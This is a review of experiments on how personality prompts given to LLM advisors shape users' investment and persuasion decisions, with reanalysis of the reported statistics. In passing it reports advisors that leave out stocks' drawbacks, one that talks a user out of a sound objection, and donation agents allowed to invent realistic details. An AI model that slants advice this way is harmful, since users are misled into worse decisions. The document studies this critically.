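The researchers recruited 60 people from universities in the UK and Japan and paid them £10 an hour. Each person used two advisors. In the personality experiment, 31 people compared an extroverted advisor with a conscientious one. The other 29 compared two advisors with no assigned personality, one that knew their investment preferences and one that didn't. All the advisors ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024.

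Each participant played one of three invented investors, rather than investing their own money or asking about their own needs. The researchers had designed these investors with financial experts. One wanted growth, one wanted a steady income and one was happy to take risks. If participants had acted for themselves, they would have wanted different things, and the researchers would have had no common standard for judging their choices.

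The steady-income investor is Jason Matthews, a married 30-year-old without children who works in IT at an insurance company. Jason is a cautious planner who wants reliable returns. This translates into three preferences: value stocks (shares that are cheap relative to the company's earnings or assets), regular dividends, and "defensive" companies whose business holds up when the economy weakens. The experts chose four stocks for each investor and ranked them. On their conference poster, Takayanagi and colleagues show the ranking for Jason:

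| Expert's rank | Stock | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coca-Cola | 3/3 |
| 2 | Walmart | 2/3 |
| 3 | JPMorgan Chase | 1/3 |
| 4 | Amazon | 0/3 |

The scores appear to count how many of the three preferences each stock meets. A good ranking therefore shows that the participant worked out which companies suited Jason, whether or not those shares later made money. The task is narrower than real financial advice, which would cover questions such as how much to invest and whether to own individual stocks at all.

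The researchers scored each ranking with Spearman's rho, which is 1 for a perfect match with the expert's ranking and averages 0 for random rankings. Someone who put Amazon first for Jason and the other three in the right order would score −0.2.

### The two conversations

According to slides by Takayanagi and colleagues, participants completed a short training session, read about the investor they were to play, and then talked to the advisor in two stages.

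In the first stage, preference elicitation, the advisor asked participants what kind of investments they wanted. Participants answered in character and could ask questions, such as what a dividend was. The model then wrote a summary of the investor's preferences.

In the second stage, the participant and the advisor discussed the four stocks one at a time. The advisor had information about each company, including its share price and material from its earnings calls, and was supposed to help the participant judge how well the stock fitted the investor. Afterwards, the participant ranked the four stocks by how likely they would be to buy them and rated the advisor on seven statements. The participant then repeated the whole process with the second advisor.

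In the first stage, the advisor often got the investor's preferences wrong. The researchers counted how many it identified correctly and compared this with human financial experts doing the same job.

| Investor | Human experts | LLM advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 78% | 78% |
| Steady income | 89% | 82% |
| Risk-taking | 89% | 53% |
| Average | 85% | 70% |

Some errors came from the participants. For example, a participant might ask for "non-cyclical" stocks, which are fairly stable when the economy weakens, and later express interest in consumer discretionary companies, which are sensitive to the economy. Other errors came from the model. In one case, a user asked for aggressive growth, but the model recommended utilities that pay dividends because it had inferred from an earlier remark about "stable companies" that the user was cautious. When users contradicted themselves, the model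 sometimes picked one of the two preferences without checking.

These errors mattered in the experiment without personalities. Users of the advisor that didn't know their preferences had an average rho of 0.110, compared with 0.310 for the advisor that did. With the second advisor, the average was 0.481 when elicitation succeeded (the advisor got at least half the preferences right) and −0.228 when it failed. These averages suggest that elicitation succeeded for 22 of the 29 people and failed for 7. The gap of 0.7 between the two groups is large even for such small numbers.

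How well an advisor understands the user may thus matter far more than its personality. Differences in that understanding also add noise to the personality experiment, because both advisors used the preferences they had elicited.

### What the two personalities included

Despite their names, the two advisors differed on all five traits. The table gives each setting with the corresponding descriptor from *PersonaLLM*.

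| Trait | "Extroverted" advisor | "Conscientious" advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | high (extroverted) | low (introverted) |
| Agreeableness | high (agreeable) | low (antagonistic) |
| Openness | high (open to experience) | low (closed to experience) |
| Conscientiousness | low (unconscientious) | high (conscientious) |
| Neuroticism | low (emotionally stable) | high (neurotic) |

The labels "extroverted" and "conscientious" leave out other differences between the two advisors. The extroverted advisor was also meant to be careless, and the conscientious one was also meant to be antagonistic and neurotic. The extroverted advisor's kindness or calm could explain why people preferred it, and its carelessness could explain any worse advice.

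The experiment didn't test an advisor that was both friendly and careful, which is presumably what most developers would want to build. Such an advisor might be popular and give good advice if carelessness caused the harm, but if enthusiasm or agreeableness caused it, adding "conscientious" to the prompt might not be enough to prevent it.

Some traits may also have come through more strongly than others. If neuroticism was much more noticeable than conscientiousness, as it was in GPT-5.2's conversations, users of the "conscientious" advisor may mostly have noticed that it was anxious.

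### The results

The main results of Takayanagi and colleagues are below. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two personalities had the same effect.

| Outcome | Extroverted | Conscientious | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert (rho), all users | 0.122 | 0.26 | none |
| Agreement with the expert (rho), after successful elicitation | 0.243 | 0.365 | none |
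| Intention to use the advisor (1–7) | 5.46 | 4.89 | 0.005 |

The paper's text gives the second comparison as 0.365 against 0.26, but 0.26 is the conscientious advisor's average among all users. The correct figure, in the paper's table, is 0.243, which makes the gap slightly larger.

According to the slides, the conscientious advisor "consistently" led to better rankings. It had the higher average in both rows, but the people in the second row are also in the first, so the second row doesn't independently confirm the first.

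### Whether the difference in rankings exceeds chance

The two advisors' averages differ by 0.138, or about two-thirds of a swap of adjacent stocks per person. The paper reports no significance test for this difference, and the published averages are not enough for an exact one. The calculation below roughly estimates how large a difference chance alone would produce.

Suppose that scores in the experiment varied as much as random rankings do, with a standard deviation of 0.577, and that a person's score with one advisor was unrelated to their score with the other. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

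0.577 × √(1/31 + 1/31) ≈ 0.147

The observed difference of 0.138 is about 0.9 times its standard error of 0.147. If the two advisors had the same effect on decisions, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear about 35% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.43, so the extroverted advisor could have been slightly better.

A few people's rankings are enough to produce such a gap. If four of the 31 people had ranked the stocks perfectly with one advisor but moved the worst stock to the top with the other, and everyone else had scored the same with both, the averages would have differed by 0.155.

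The calculation may overstate the noise, because the same people used both advisors. Someone who is good at the task should do well with both, and comparing people with themselves removes that source of variation. But 0.138 would reach the usual threshold of statistical significance only if the correlation between people's two scores were about 0.77 or higher. That is unlikely with a four-item ranking, where a single changed opinion can move a score by more than 1. The scores could also have varied less than random ones, but 0.138 would reach the threshold only if they varied less than half as much. Reanalyzing each person's pair of scores would show whether 0.138 is statistically significant.

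The difference after successful elicitation is weaker evidence, because it is smaller (0.122) and comes from fewer people.

By the same calculation, the conscientious advisor's average of 0.26 is 2.5 standard errors above zero, and the extroverted advisor's average of 0.122 is 1.2 standard errors above. So people who used the conscientious advisor probably did better than random guessing, while people who used the extroverted one may not have. But both averages, and the direct comparison between them, are also compatible with a true value of about 0.19 for each advisor, so the results don't show that only the conscientious advisor worked.

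The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. With 31 people, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.41, or two swaps per person. To have the same chance of detecting a true difference of 0.138, they would need about 275 people who each used both advisors. The lack of a clear difference is therefore not evidence that personality has no effect on decisions. A developer can't infer from this experiment whether an extroverted advisor is safe or harmful.

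### How people rated the advisors

The seven statements that participants rated covered these points:

- whether the advisor understood their needs
- whether they felt content to rely on it (emotional trust)
- whether it knew the stocks well
- whether they would use it as an aid (intention to use)
- whether its suggestions were good
- whether it provided financial knowledge
- whether they were satisfied overall

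The clearest result was for people's intention to use the advisor. The extroverted advisor scored 0.57 points higher than the conscientious one on the seven-point scale (p = 0.005). The conscientious advisor still averaged 4.89, above the middle of the scale, so people were generally willing to use it too.

The researchers compared the two personalities on seven ratings and tested each rating twice, once for all users and once for those whose preferences the advisor had elicited successfully. That makes 14 chances of a false positive. If none of the ratings really differed and the tests were independent, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

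The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The result for intention to use meets the threshold of about 0.007 for seven tests but narrowly misses the threshold of about 0.0036 for 14. Someone who is satisfied with an advisor will probably also want to use it, so the ratings overlap and the correction is stricter than necessary here. I think the preference for the extroverted advisor is probably real, but I wouldn't rely on the exact size of the difference.

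The result for emotional trust is weaker. The extroverted advisor scored significantly higher only in the subgroup where elicitation succeeded, and the p-value of 0.034 is not significant under either correction. Who was in this subgroup also depended on how the first conversation went. If an advisor's manner affected how openly people described their preferences, it also affected who was in the subgroup, and a comparison within it could be misleading.

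Satisfaction did not differ significantly (p = 0.179), but the paper's abstract says that users reported increased satisfaction with the extroverted advisor. The poster also lists "+5.88% greater satisfaction", about 0.3 points on the scale, as a finding without giving the p-value. Users may really have been more satisfied with the extroverted advisor, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

The ratings also seem to come from fewer people than the rankings. The average for intention to use is 5.46, which 31 people giving whole-number ratings could not have produced. A total of 169 gives 5.45, and a total of 170 gives 5.48. The averages in the paper's table fit 26 raters, or 17 after successful elicitation, so five people's ratings may be missing from the main comparison. If those five disliked the extroverted advisor, including their ratings would reduce its advantage.

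Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that users cannot distinguish good advice from bad and that personality, not accuracy, drives trust. The personality experiment is limited evidence for this, because it isn't clear that one advisor's advice was worse. A more direct test would check whether people who ranked the stocks badly gave their advisor lower ratings. The experiment without personalities offers some more support. The advisor that knew people's preferences had a higher average rho, but people rated it significantly higher only on the financial knowledge it provided. This is also consistent with the experiments by Jones and colleagues, whose participants often followed an assistant that had always been wrong.

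### Cheerful wording and missing drawbacks

To explain the lower scores, Takayanagi and colleagues read the conversations and counted words. The extroverted advisor used more positive words and fewer words that were negative or expressed uncertainty. It tended to describe a stock's strengths and leave out serious drawbacks, whereas the conscientious advisor presented both sides. The researchers suggest that users of the extroverted advisor therefore missed the reasons not to buy.

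The explanation works only if extra praise makes unsuitable stocks look better by a wider margin than suitable ones, since praise that helped all four stocks equally would not change their ranking. This is plausible because unsuitable stocks have more drawbacks to leave out. For Jason, an honest account of Coca-Cola would include few drawbacks, while one of Amazon would mention that it pays no regular dividend, is not a value stock and is sensitive to the economy. An advisor that mentioned only good points would make the two companies sound similar, leaving the user without the information needed to rank them.

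The procedure makes such a loss more likely. People discussed the stocks one at a time, so they had to remember what the advisor had said about each and compare the stocks themselves. Recommending every stock would have been harder if the advisor had compared all four in one reply.

An illustration in the paper shows how an advisor can argue a user out of a sound objection. The user prefers stocks that can withstand economic fluctuations and doubts that Amazon is one of them. The advisor replies that Amazon's cloud business brings in a lot of revenue and depends less on the economy. This may be true, but the expert ranked Amazon last for an investor like Jason, so the user's doubt was right. The dialogue illustrates the system in general, not the extroverted advisor, so advisors without a cheerful personality may make this mistake too.

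The word counts are good evidence that the prompts changed the advisors' language, but they don't show which facts an advisor left out. For example, "Great question!" adds a positive word but gives no information about a stock. "Profits fell by half last year" is an important warning even though it contains no words expressing uncertainty. The conscientious advisor's high neuroticism may also explain some of the difference in word counts, since an advisor told to be neurotic would probably use more negative words however thorough it was.

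The reading of the conversations is more relevant, because it concerns what the advisors mentioned. The researchers could test their explanation further using the conversations they already have, which should include 248 discussions of stocks (31 people, two advisors and four stocks). For each stock, a financial expert could list the drawbacks that matter to the investor. Raters could then record which of these drawbacks the advisor mentioned, using versions rewritten in a neutral style to hide which advisor was speaking. If the explanation is right, people should have ranked a stock too high more often when the advisor left out its drawbacks, regardless of the advisor's personality.

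Two later experiments make parts of the explanation more believable, although neither varied an advisor's personality. The first bears on whether a cheerful context can change a recommendation. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had models choose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing images unrelated to the returns. Positive images made the models choose the risky asset 16.8 percentage points more often. Yet their estimates of the probability that the risky asset was good hardly changed and stayed close to correct. A cheerful trait prompt might work similarly, in which case a developer couldn't rule out slanted advice by checking that the model estimates the risks correctly.

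The second experiment tests whether slanted advice leads to worse decisions. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The chatbot had just as much influence when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. So people follow slanted advice even when one option is clearly worse, but a chatbot that promotes a particular fund is a stronger influence than an advisor that is too positive about every stock.

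Each advisor decided what to say about the stocks, so even a large difference in rankings would not have shown whether tone or content caused it. Rahman and colleagues later avoided much of this problem by holding their advisor's recommendation and evidence constant.

### The comparison with an ordinary advisor

The closest baseline for judging whether adding a personality helps is the advisor in the other experiment that knew users' preferences but had no assigned personality. Its users had an average rho of 0.310, higher than with either the conscientious advisor (0.26) or the extroverted one (0.122). Read literally, these figures suggest that both personalities made users' decisions worse, especially the extroverted one.

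However, different people used the ordinary advisor. They may have been better at the task or played a different mix of investors. The mix matters because elicitation went much worse for the risk-taking investor than for the other two. The numbers are also too small for a firm conclusion. By the same rough calculation as before, the standard error for a comparison between the two experiments is about 0.15. The conscientious advisor's shortfall of 0.05 is well within one standard error, and the extroverted advisor's shortfall of 0.19 is about 1.3 standard errors.

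The personality experiment also lacked a group that ranked the stocks without any advisor. Jason is described as wanting resilient companies and regular dividends, so many people could probably guess that Coca-Cola suits him better than Amazon. Without such a group, we cannot tell whether the extroverted advisor's users did badly because it misled them or because it added nothing to what they already knew.

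### Later research

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. The closest independent test is Chang's (2025) master's thesis, *Impact of LLM Introversion and Extraversion on User Choice Closure*. Chang trained one version of Llama 3 8B to be introverted and another to be extroverted, added a matching prompt to each, and tested them on 32 people. The participants divided money between investment funds and chose insurance for studying abroad.

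The extroverted advisor made people more willing to try high-risk investments, while the introverted one steered them toward medium-risk options. For insurance decisions, the extroverted advisor also gave people a stronger sense that the decision was settled (choice closure). In the investment task, choice closure did not differ reliably between the two advisors, which Chang attributes to the mental effort the task required.

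Chang designed the advisors to differ only in extraversion, so the thesis avoids the worst problem of the five-trait bundles. Its results suggest that an extroverted advisor can encourage risk even when it hasn't been told to be careless. But the sample was no larger, and Chang also tested whether the effects depended on people's agreeableness, extraversion, unease with technology and risk tolerance, which again creates many chances for false positives.

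Taking more risk would be a worse decision for Jason, but it might be a better one for the risk-taking investor. If extroverted advisors generally push people toward risk, averaging over the three investors in Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment could hide harm to one and benefit to another. Future experiments should report results for each type of investor separately.

*Fund2Persona* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as showing that an advisor's personality affects both how suitable the advice is and how much people trust it. The evidence for an effect on suitability is much weaker than the citation implies.

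Their own work uses newer models but asks a different question. They built advisor personas from the public filings of real investment funds. Each persona specified details such as investment beliefs, attitude to risk and responses to market events, which a model prompted with Big Five traits has to infer from words like "extroverted". An LLM then played 50 investors, each of whom talked to an advisor whose approach suited them and to a generic one. A second LLM preferred the suitable advisor in only 51% of comparisons after three exchanges, but in 69% after five. No human investors took part, so the result is weak evidence about investors' decisions, but it suggests that specifying how an advisor should invest can improve its advice, at least as judged by an LLM.

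It is hard to predict what repeating the experiment with a current model would show. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes when it asks about preferences, which would remove some of the noise. It might also mention a stock's drawbacks even when its manner is cheerful. But a model that is better at playing characters might also play a careless one more convincingly.

Researchers who repeat the experiment could use longer lists of stocks and recruit fewer participants. With ten stocks, about 90 people would be enough to detect a true difference of 0.138, rather than 275. But each person would have to discuss ten stocks with each advisor, and tired participants might stop paying attention. Six stocks would be a reasonable compromise and would require about 165 people.

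Finding out which trait is responsible would take a larger experiment. With 16 combinations of high and low traits and four stocks, researchers would need about 550 people to detect an effect of 0.138 from any single trait, but it took all five traits together to produce that difference. If each contributed equally, each trait's effect would be only about 0.03, and the experiment would need almost 14,000 people. It would cost far less to start with the comparison that matters most to developers, between a friendly advisor told to be careful and one told to be careless.

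## Experiments that varied the advisor's manner and fixed its recommendation

A personality prompt can influence a user's decision by changing the content of the advice, such as which option the model recommends or which facts it mentions. It can also change the advisor's manner, so that the user responds differently to the same advice because the advisor sounds cheerful, gloomy or sure of itself. Both effects were possible when Takayanagi and colleagues compared their extroverted and conscientious advisors.

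Researchers can partly control for the content of advice by deciding in advance what the model will recommend. If an extraverted advisor and a reserved one argue for the same option and users still decide differently, the difference can't be due to which option the advisor recommended. A strict test of manner also has to fix the evidence the advisor presents, and the experiments below differ in how far they did so.

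### Three stocks and an assigned ranking

Rahman and colleagues asked 240 US adults with investing experience to rank three real but unnamed drug makers as long-term investments. Each company's card had market data from June 2026 on the front and a case for and a case against buying its shares on the back. The researchers wanted a choice with no single right answer, and they seem to have succeeded, since participants' first rankings included all six possible orders.

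Each participant then discussed the stocks with an advisor built on GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The researchers gave the advisor one of the six rankings to defend as its own judgment. They rotated through the six without regard to what the participant had chosen. The advisor followed a script:

1. State the ranking and ask why the participant preferred their own top stock.
2. Support the advisor's top stock with figures.
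3. Compare the first stock with the second, conceding a strength of the second.
4. Compare the second with the third in the same way.
5. Restate the case in terms of current finances, long-term growth and risk.
6. Summarize.

The advisor could use only the facts on the cards and could not ask anyone to change their ranking. Participants had to send at least five messages and had up to ten minutes.

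The experiment varied the advisor's style and its arguments independently, with 60 participants in each of four groups. For half the participants, the advisor's style matched their own Big Five profile, which the researchers measured with a 20-item questionnaire and converted into a trait prompt. The other half got plain statements in a flat tone. Within each half, 60 participants got arguments fitted to their circumstances. Their prompts contained facts such as age, occupation, income and personal values, and an instruction to connect every reply to at least one concrete fact about the person's life. An investor who valued stability might read "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".

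To check that the content stayed fixed, the researchers had another LLM review all 240 conversations with the group labels hidden. The advisor defended its assigned ranking in every conversation and used about the same share of the available evidence whether or not its style or arguments were fitted.

### Measuring movement between two rankings

The researchers measured the distance between two rankings with the Spearman footrule, which adds up how many places each item has shifted:

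F(x, y) = sum over all stocks of |position in ranking x − position in ranking y|

In the paper's example, a participant starts with the ranking B, A, C and the advisor defends A, B, C. Stocks A and B are each one place from where the advisor puts them and C is in the same place, so the distance is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The participant ends with A, B, C, at a distance of 0. Movement toward the advisor is the initial distance minus the final distance, or 2 − 0 = 2. If the participant ended with B, C, A instead, the final distance would be 4 and the movement would be 2 − 4 = −2.

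The footrule is a coarse measure for three stocks because it can only be 0, 2 or 4. It is 4 for a complete reversal, but also for a ranking that moves the bottom stock to the top and keeps the other two in order. Rahman and colleagues therefore also counted the pairs of stocks in the opposite order, which gives 3 for the reversal and 2 for the other ranking. Their conclusions stayed the same.

Of the 240 people, 35 already agreed with the advisor and so couldn't move closer to it. For the others, the researchers also divided each person's movement by their initial distance from the advisor, which gives the share of that distance they covered. This is the weight of advice applied to rankings.

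Because the advisor's ranking was assigned by rotation, people who changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice would have moved away from that ranking about as often as toward it, so their average movement would have been close to zero. In fact, only one participant ended farther from the advisor than they began.

### Fitted arguments and fitted style

For each kind of fitting, the table compares the 120 people who received it with the 120 who didn't. The row for share of distance leaves out people who agreed with the advisor from the start.

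| Outcome | Style not fitted | Style fitted | Arguments not fitted | Arguments fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Movement toward the advisor (footrule) | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Share of available distance covered | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Growth in preference for the advisor's top stock over its bottom one (points) | 29.2 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 27.6 |

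Fitted arguments made people more likely to reconsider and moved their rankings toward the advisor. Both effects remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

The effect of fitted style is less certain. It raised the share of people who reconsidered by 12.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.044. But this was one of eight decision measures, and correcting for multiple comparisons raised the p-value to 0.351. Fitted style also didn't move rankings toward the advisor's. Among people who changed their ranking, the average movement was about 2.3 for the 64 with a fitted style and 3.1 for the 49 without. A fitted style may have made people more willing to reconsider but not more willing to agree, or the extra changes may have been due to chance.

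The published percentages also imply a result for each of the four groups:

| | Style not fitted | Style fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments not fitted | 27% reconsidered | 43% |
| Arguments fitted | 55% | 63% |

The top row matters most to a developer deciding whether to add a personality to an otherwise ordinary advisor. It shows a difference of 17 points, but with 60 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 34. The estimate for movement is also imprecise. The difference between fitted and flat style was −0.03, with an interval from roughly −0.43 to 0.37, so a fitted style could still have up to three-quarters of the effect of fitted arguments.

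The last row of the first table is based on participants' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely they would be to invest in each stock. After the conversation, the rating of the advisor's top stock had risen by about 27 points relative to that of its bottom stock, whether or not the arguments were fitted. Fitting the arguments therefore changed how participants ranked the stocks but did not detectably change how strongly they leaned toward the advisor's favourite. It isn't clear why the two measures gave different results.

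Neither kind of fitting detectably changed how people rated the advisor on trust, intelligence and similar measures, but people who received fitted arguments said the advisor had influenced them more.

Participants noticed the change in content more easily than the change in manner. Arguments that referred to their own lives raised their ratings of how personal the advice was by 2.18 points on a seven-point scale, while the fitted style raised the corresponding rating by only 0.51. Rahman and colleagues therefore say that they compared two particular implementations, and that a stronger style might have had a larger effect.

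Fitted arguments belong to the content route because they changed which considerations the advisor stressed, even though the facts stayed the same. A trait prompt can also change which considerations the advisor stresses, if the developer allows this.

### The same arguments with and without warmth

*Personalized to Persuade* gave every participant the same arguments and varied how an assistant delivered them. The 407 participants read about a fictional city that planned a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks, which would leave less money for other services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4 that presented pre-written counterarguments. For some participants, the assistant was warm, meaning it praised their questions and used emojis. For some, it explained the arguments with analogies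 from their work, studies or hobbies.

The plain assistant, which used neither warmth nor analogies, was the most persuasive, as measured by changes in people's confidence. Adding only warmth or only analogies made the assistant less persuasive, while adding both left it about as persuasive as the plain version. But people's decisions did not differ detectably between the four groups. In every group, most of the people who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

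This is a stricter test of manner than Rahman and colleagues' because the researchers wrote the arguments in advance. Its results partly contradict the impressions view, since warmth changed people's confidence even though the arguments were the same. But the change was the opposite of what critics of warm chatbots fear, possibly because praise and emojis seem out of place in a discussion of flood risk. The lack of an effect on decisions is weaker evidence than it looks, because so many people in every group switched that a more persuasive manner could have swayed only a limited number more.

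Personalized arguments helped the stock advisor but hurt the flood assistant, perhaps because the two experiments used different kinds of personalization. A person's income and age are relevant to choosing shares, so an argument that mentions them can give that person a better reason. An analogy from gardening may make a flood barrier easier to picture, but it isn't a reason to reject the budget. Nobody has tested both kinds of personalization in one experiment.

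### Extraversion in a debate

*Bytes of a Feather* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) reports the largest test of a single trait. In the study, 1,000 people in the UK talked with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a question such as whether the rich should pay more tax or whether space exploration is worth the money. The system prompt made the model extraverted or introverted and told it which side to argue. Participants answered four questions on the topic, each on a five-point scale, before and after the conversation.

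On average, participants' opinions shifted toward the model's side by 0.198 points when it was extraverted and by 0.200 when it was introverted. They also rated the two versions about equally persuasive (3.63 and 3.58 out of 5). With 500 people per version, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, so a large effect of extraversion in this setting is unlikely.

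The prompts did change the model's manner. Participants rated the extraverted model warmer (3.42 versus 3.03 out of 5) and exchanged slightly more messages with it. In simulated conversations, another LLM identified the intended personality in 47 of 50 cases. A weak prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the equal shifts.

Eder and colleagues fixed the model's side of the debate but let it choose its arguments. The prompts may have encouraged different arguments, since they drew on research showing that extraverts speak more abstractly and introverts more concretely. Personality could therefore affect both content and manner to some extent, yet people's opinions shifted equally, which suggests that neither had much effect unless the two effects cancelled out. This counts against the idea that an extraverted advisor is generally more persuasive. It is less informative about whether such an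 advisor leaves out drawbacks, because a debater assigned a side is supposed to leave out the other side's best points.

The opinion assigned to the model mattered more than its personality. People moved farther when the model disagreed with them, although they rated it as less persuasive than a model that shared their view. Some of this movement would probably happen without any conversation. People who give an unusually strong answer on a questionnaire tend to give a milder one the next time, and for someone who disagrees with the model, a milder answer counts as movement toward it. Rahman and colleagues similarly found that investors who began farther from the advisor's ranking moved more, even though they judged the ranking less correct. But those investors had farther to go, and they covered no larger a share of the distance than the others did.

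### Optimism and pessimism in a request for donations

Genç and colleagues held less of the content constant. Their 360 participants from the UK and the EU spent three minutes with a GPT-4o agent that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. The eight agents covered every combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. None of these is a Big Five trait, though pessimism resembles the gloomy side of neuroticism. Afterwards, participants imagined having €10 to spare and said how much they would give.

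Donations did not differ significantly among the eight agents (p = 0.07). When the researchers grouped the agents by attitude, people gave more when the agent was pessimistic, but the difference was small (roughly 0.2 standard deviations) and of borderline significance (p = 0.05). Authority and reasoning style made no detectable difference. In a second task, people divided €10 between the agent's charity and one they already supported. The overall differences were again borderline, and no two agents differed reliably.

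On five-point scales, people rated the pessimistic agents 0.22 points lower for trust and 0.37 points lower for competence. Across all participants, each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of competence with €0.92 more. If those links were causal and nothing else mattered, pessimistic agents should have collected about €0.55 less per person:

0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92 ≈ 0.55

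Either something else about the pessimistic agents offset the loss of trust, or trust doesn't cause donations as much as the correlations suggest. For example, people who already intended to give might rate the agent more favorably.

The charity's request was the same in every condition, but the agents argued for it differently. The prompts told pessimistic agents never to mention hope and to focus on loss and death, while optimistic agents told success stories. Rational agents used statistics, and emotional ones used personal stories. The agents could also invent realistic details. A donor who gave more after hearing that a species was almost extinct may have been responding to that claim, true or not, rather than to a gloomy tone. The small effect of pessimism is therefore not evidence that manner has an effect independent of content.

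The lack of an effect for authority is also hard to interpret, because many people didn't notice the trait. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified an agent's attitude, 74% its reasoning style, and only 59% its authority. When an agent was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter recognized it as submissive.

### How far this explains the investors' worse rankings

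The table sets out what each group of researchers held constant and how much difference the advisor's manner made.

| Experiment | Held constant | Manner | Effect on decisions or opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Ranking, facts and order of argument | Fitted to the user or flat | No movement toward the advisor; uncertain rise in reconsideration |
| *Personalized to Persuade* | Arguments | Warm or neutral | Decisions unchanged; warmth alone less persuasive |
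| Eder and colleagues | Side of the debate | Extraverted or introverted | Equal shifts in opinion |
| Genç and colleagues | Request for a donation | Eight combinations | No clear overall difference; slightly more for pessimistic agents |

Personality may affect decisions mostly through the content of the advice, which would reconcile these results with the lower scores of people who used the extroverted financial advisor. Takayanagi and colleagues let the personality affect what the advisor said about each stock, and their extroverted advisor tended to leave out drawbacks. In the other experiments, the researchers gave the model a position to argue for, so a personality had less opportunity to change the advice. Rahman and colleagues found that fitted arguments could reorder people's choices by changing the emphasis while keeping the facts the same, which makes this explanation more believable.

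The explanation is plausible but unproven. The difference between the extroverted and conscientious advisors' users could easily be chance, so there may be nothing to explain. Takayanagi and colleagues also compared people's choices with an expert's, whereas the other experiments used questions without a correct answer and could measure only whether people changed their answers. An advisor's manner could make decisions worse without affecting how much people changed their answers on average, if it led them to accept more of the bad advice and less of the good.

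Statistical power is another problem. The gap between the two financial advisors was 0.138 in Spearman's rho, or about a quarter of a standard deviation if people's rankings vary as much as random ones. If a fitted style had an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, Rahman and colleagues would have had slightly less than an even chance of detecting it. Eder and colleagues would almost certainly have detected it, but they studied opinions on public questions, which people may hold more firmly than views about an unfamiliar stock.

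Rahman and colleagues matched the advisor's style to each user rather than giving everyone the same personality. Introverted investors got a reserved advisor and extraverted investors got a lively one. This matching could have an average effect of zero even if every user responded to the advisor's manner. Suppose a lively style moves everyone 0.5 points closer to the advisor's ranking than a flat tone does, and a reserved style leaves them 0.5 points farther away. If half the users get each style, the two effects cancel out. The researchers could look for this in their existing data by comparing users who received different styles, although those groups would also differ in personality.

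Finally, the advisors had different jobs. Takayanagi and colleagues wanted theirs to give accurate information without promoting any stock, while the stock advisor in the later experiment defended its ranking with a six-step argument. More than a quarter of people reconsidered in that experiment even without any fitting. A subtle effect of manner might be easier to see when the advisor isn't already arguing hard for something.

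### An experiment to separate the two routes

To separate a personality prompt's effect on content from its effect on manner, researchers could split the advisor's work between two models. A planner would read the user's message and list the points for the reply in plain notes, including the recommendation, the facts and how certain each claim is. A writer would turn the notes into a reply without adding, dropping or reordering anything. The user would see only that reply.

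The researchers would then give the planner, the writer, both or neither a prompt for high extraversion, with no change to the other four traits. Participants would rank six stocks for an invented investor, and the researchers would compare the rankings with one that experts had fixed beforehand. These average scores are invented to show what the design could reveal:

| | Plain writer | Extraverted writer |
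|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Extraverted planner | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Let Q(planner, writer) stand for the average score, with P for plain or ordinary and E for extraverted. The full effect of an extraverted advisor is

Q(E, E) − Q(P, P) = [Q(E, P) − Q(P, P)] + [Q(E, E) − Q(E, P)]

The first bracket is the effect of content, and the second is the effect of manner once the content has changed. In this example they are −0.13 and −0.01, so almost all the harm comes from what the planner chose to include. A developer could keep the cheerful wording as long as a neutral planner chose the facts. But if the bottom right score were 0.05, cheerful wording would do considerable harm when the content was slanted but almost none when it was not. An experiment that tested only the ordinary content, like most of those above, would not detect this harm.

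If rankings of six stocks vary as much as random rankings, the researchers would need about 330 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.138 from either the planner or the writer. They would need about 1,300 people to detect a difference of 0.138 in the effect of wording depending on the content.

The planner and writer would need checking. Raters who didn't know the conditions could compare the notes with the replies to check whether the writer had made any claim sound more or less certain, which would count as a change in content.

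A further difficulty is that an advisor's manner can affect what users ask. People exchanged more messages with Eder and colleagues' extraverted model, and Rahman and colleagues' fitted style reduced the average number of messages from 12.7 to 11.5. Someone who enjoys the conversation might ask about a company's debts and so learn something that other users don't. Manner would then change the decision by changing the content. The researchers could measure this by running the experiment once with free conversation and once with fixed questions, so that everyone in the second version would receive the same facts from a given planner.

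## Whether the advisor's personality should match the user's

A developer could measure each user's traits and supply an advisor with similar ones. The idea comes from the similarity-attraction hypothesis in social psychology, which holds that people are drawn to others who share their attitudes, values and personality. Evidence that this extends to machines was already mixed before LLMs. Nass and Lee found that extraverts preferred an extraverted computer voice, but Rahman and Desai note that this preference was weaker when the computer communicated in text. Gnewuch and colleagues found that people disclosed more to an agent about as dominant as themselves. Völkel and Kaya found that agreeable people particularly liked an agreeable chatbot, but most people liked a disagreeable one less, whatever their own personality. Other researchers found either no benefit from matching or a preference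 for opposites.

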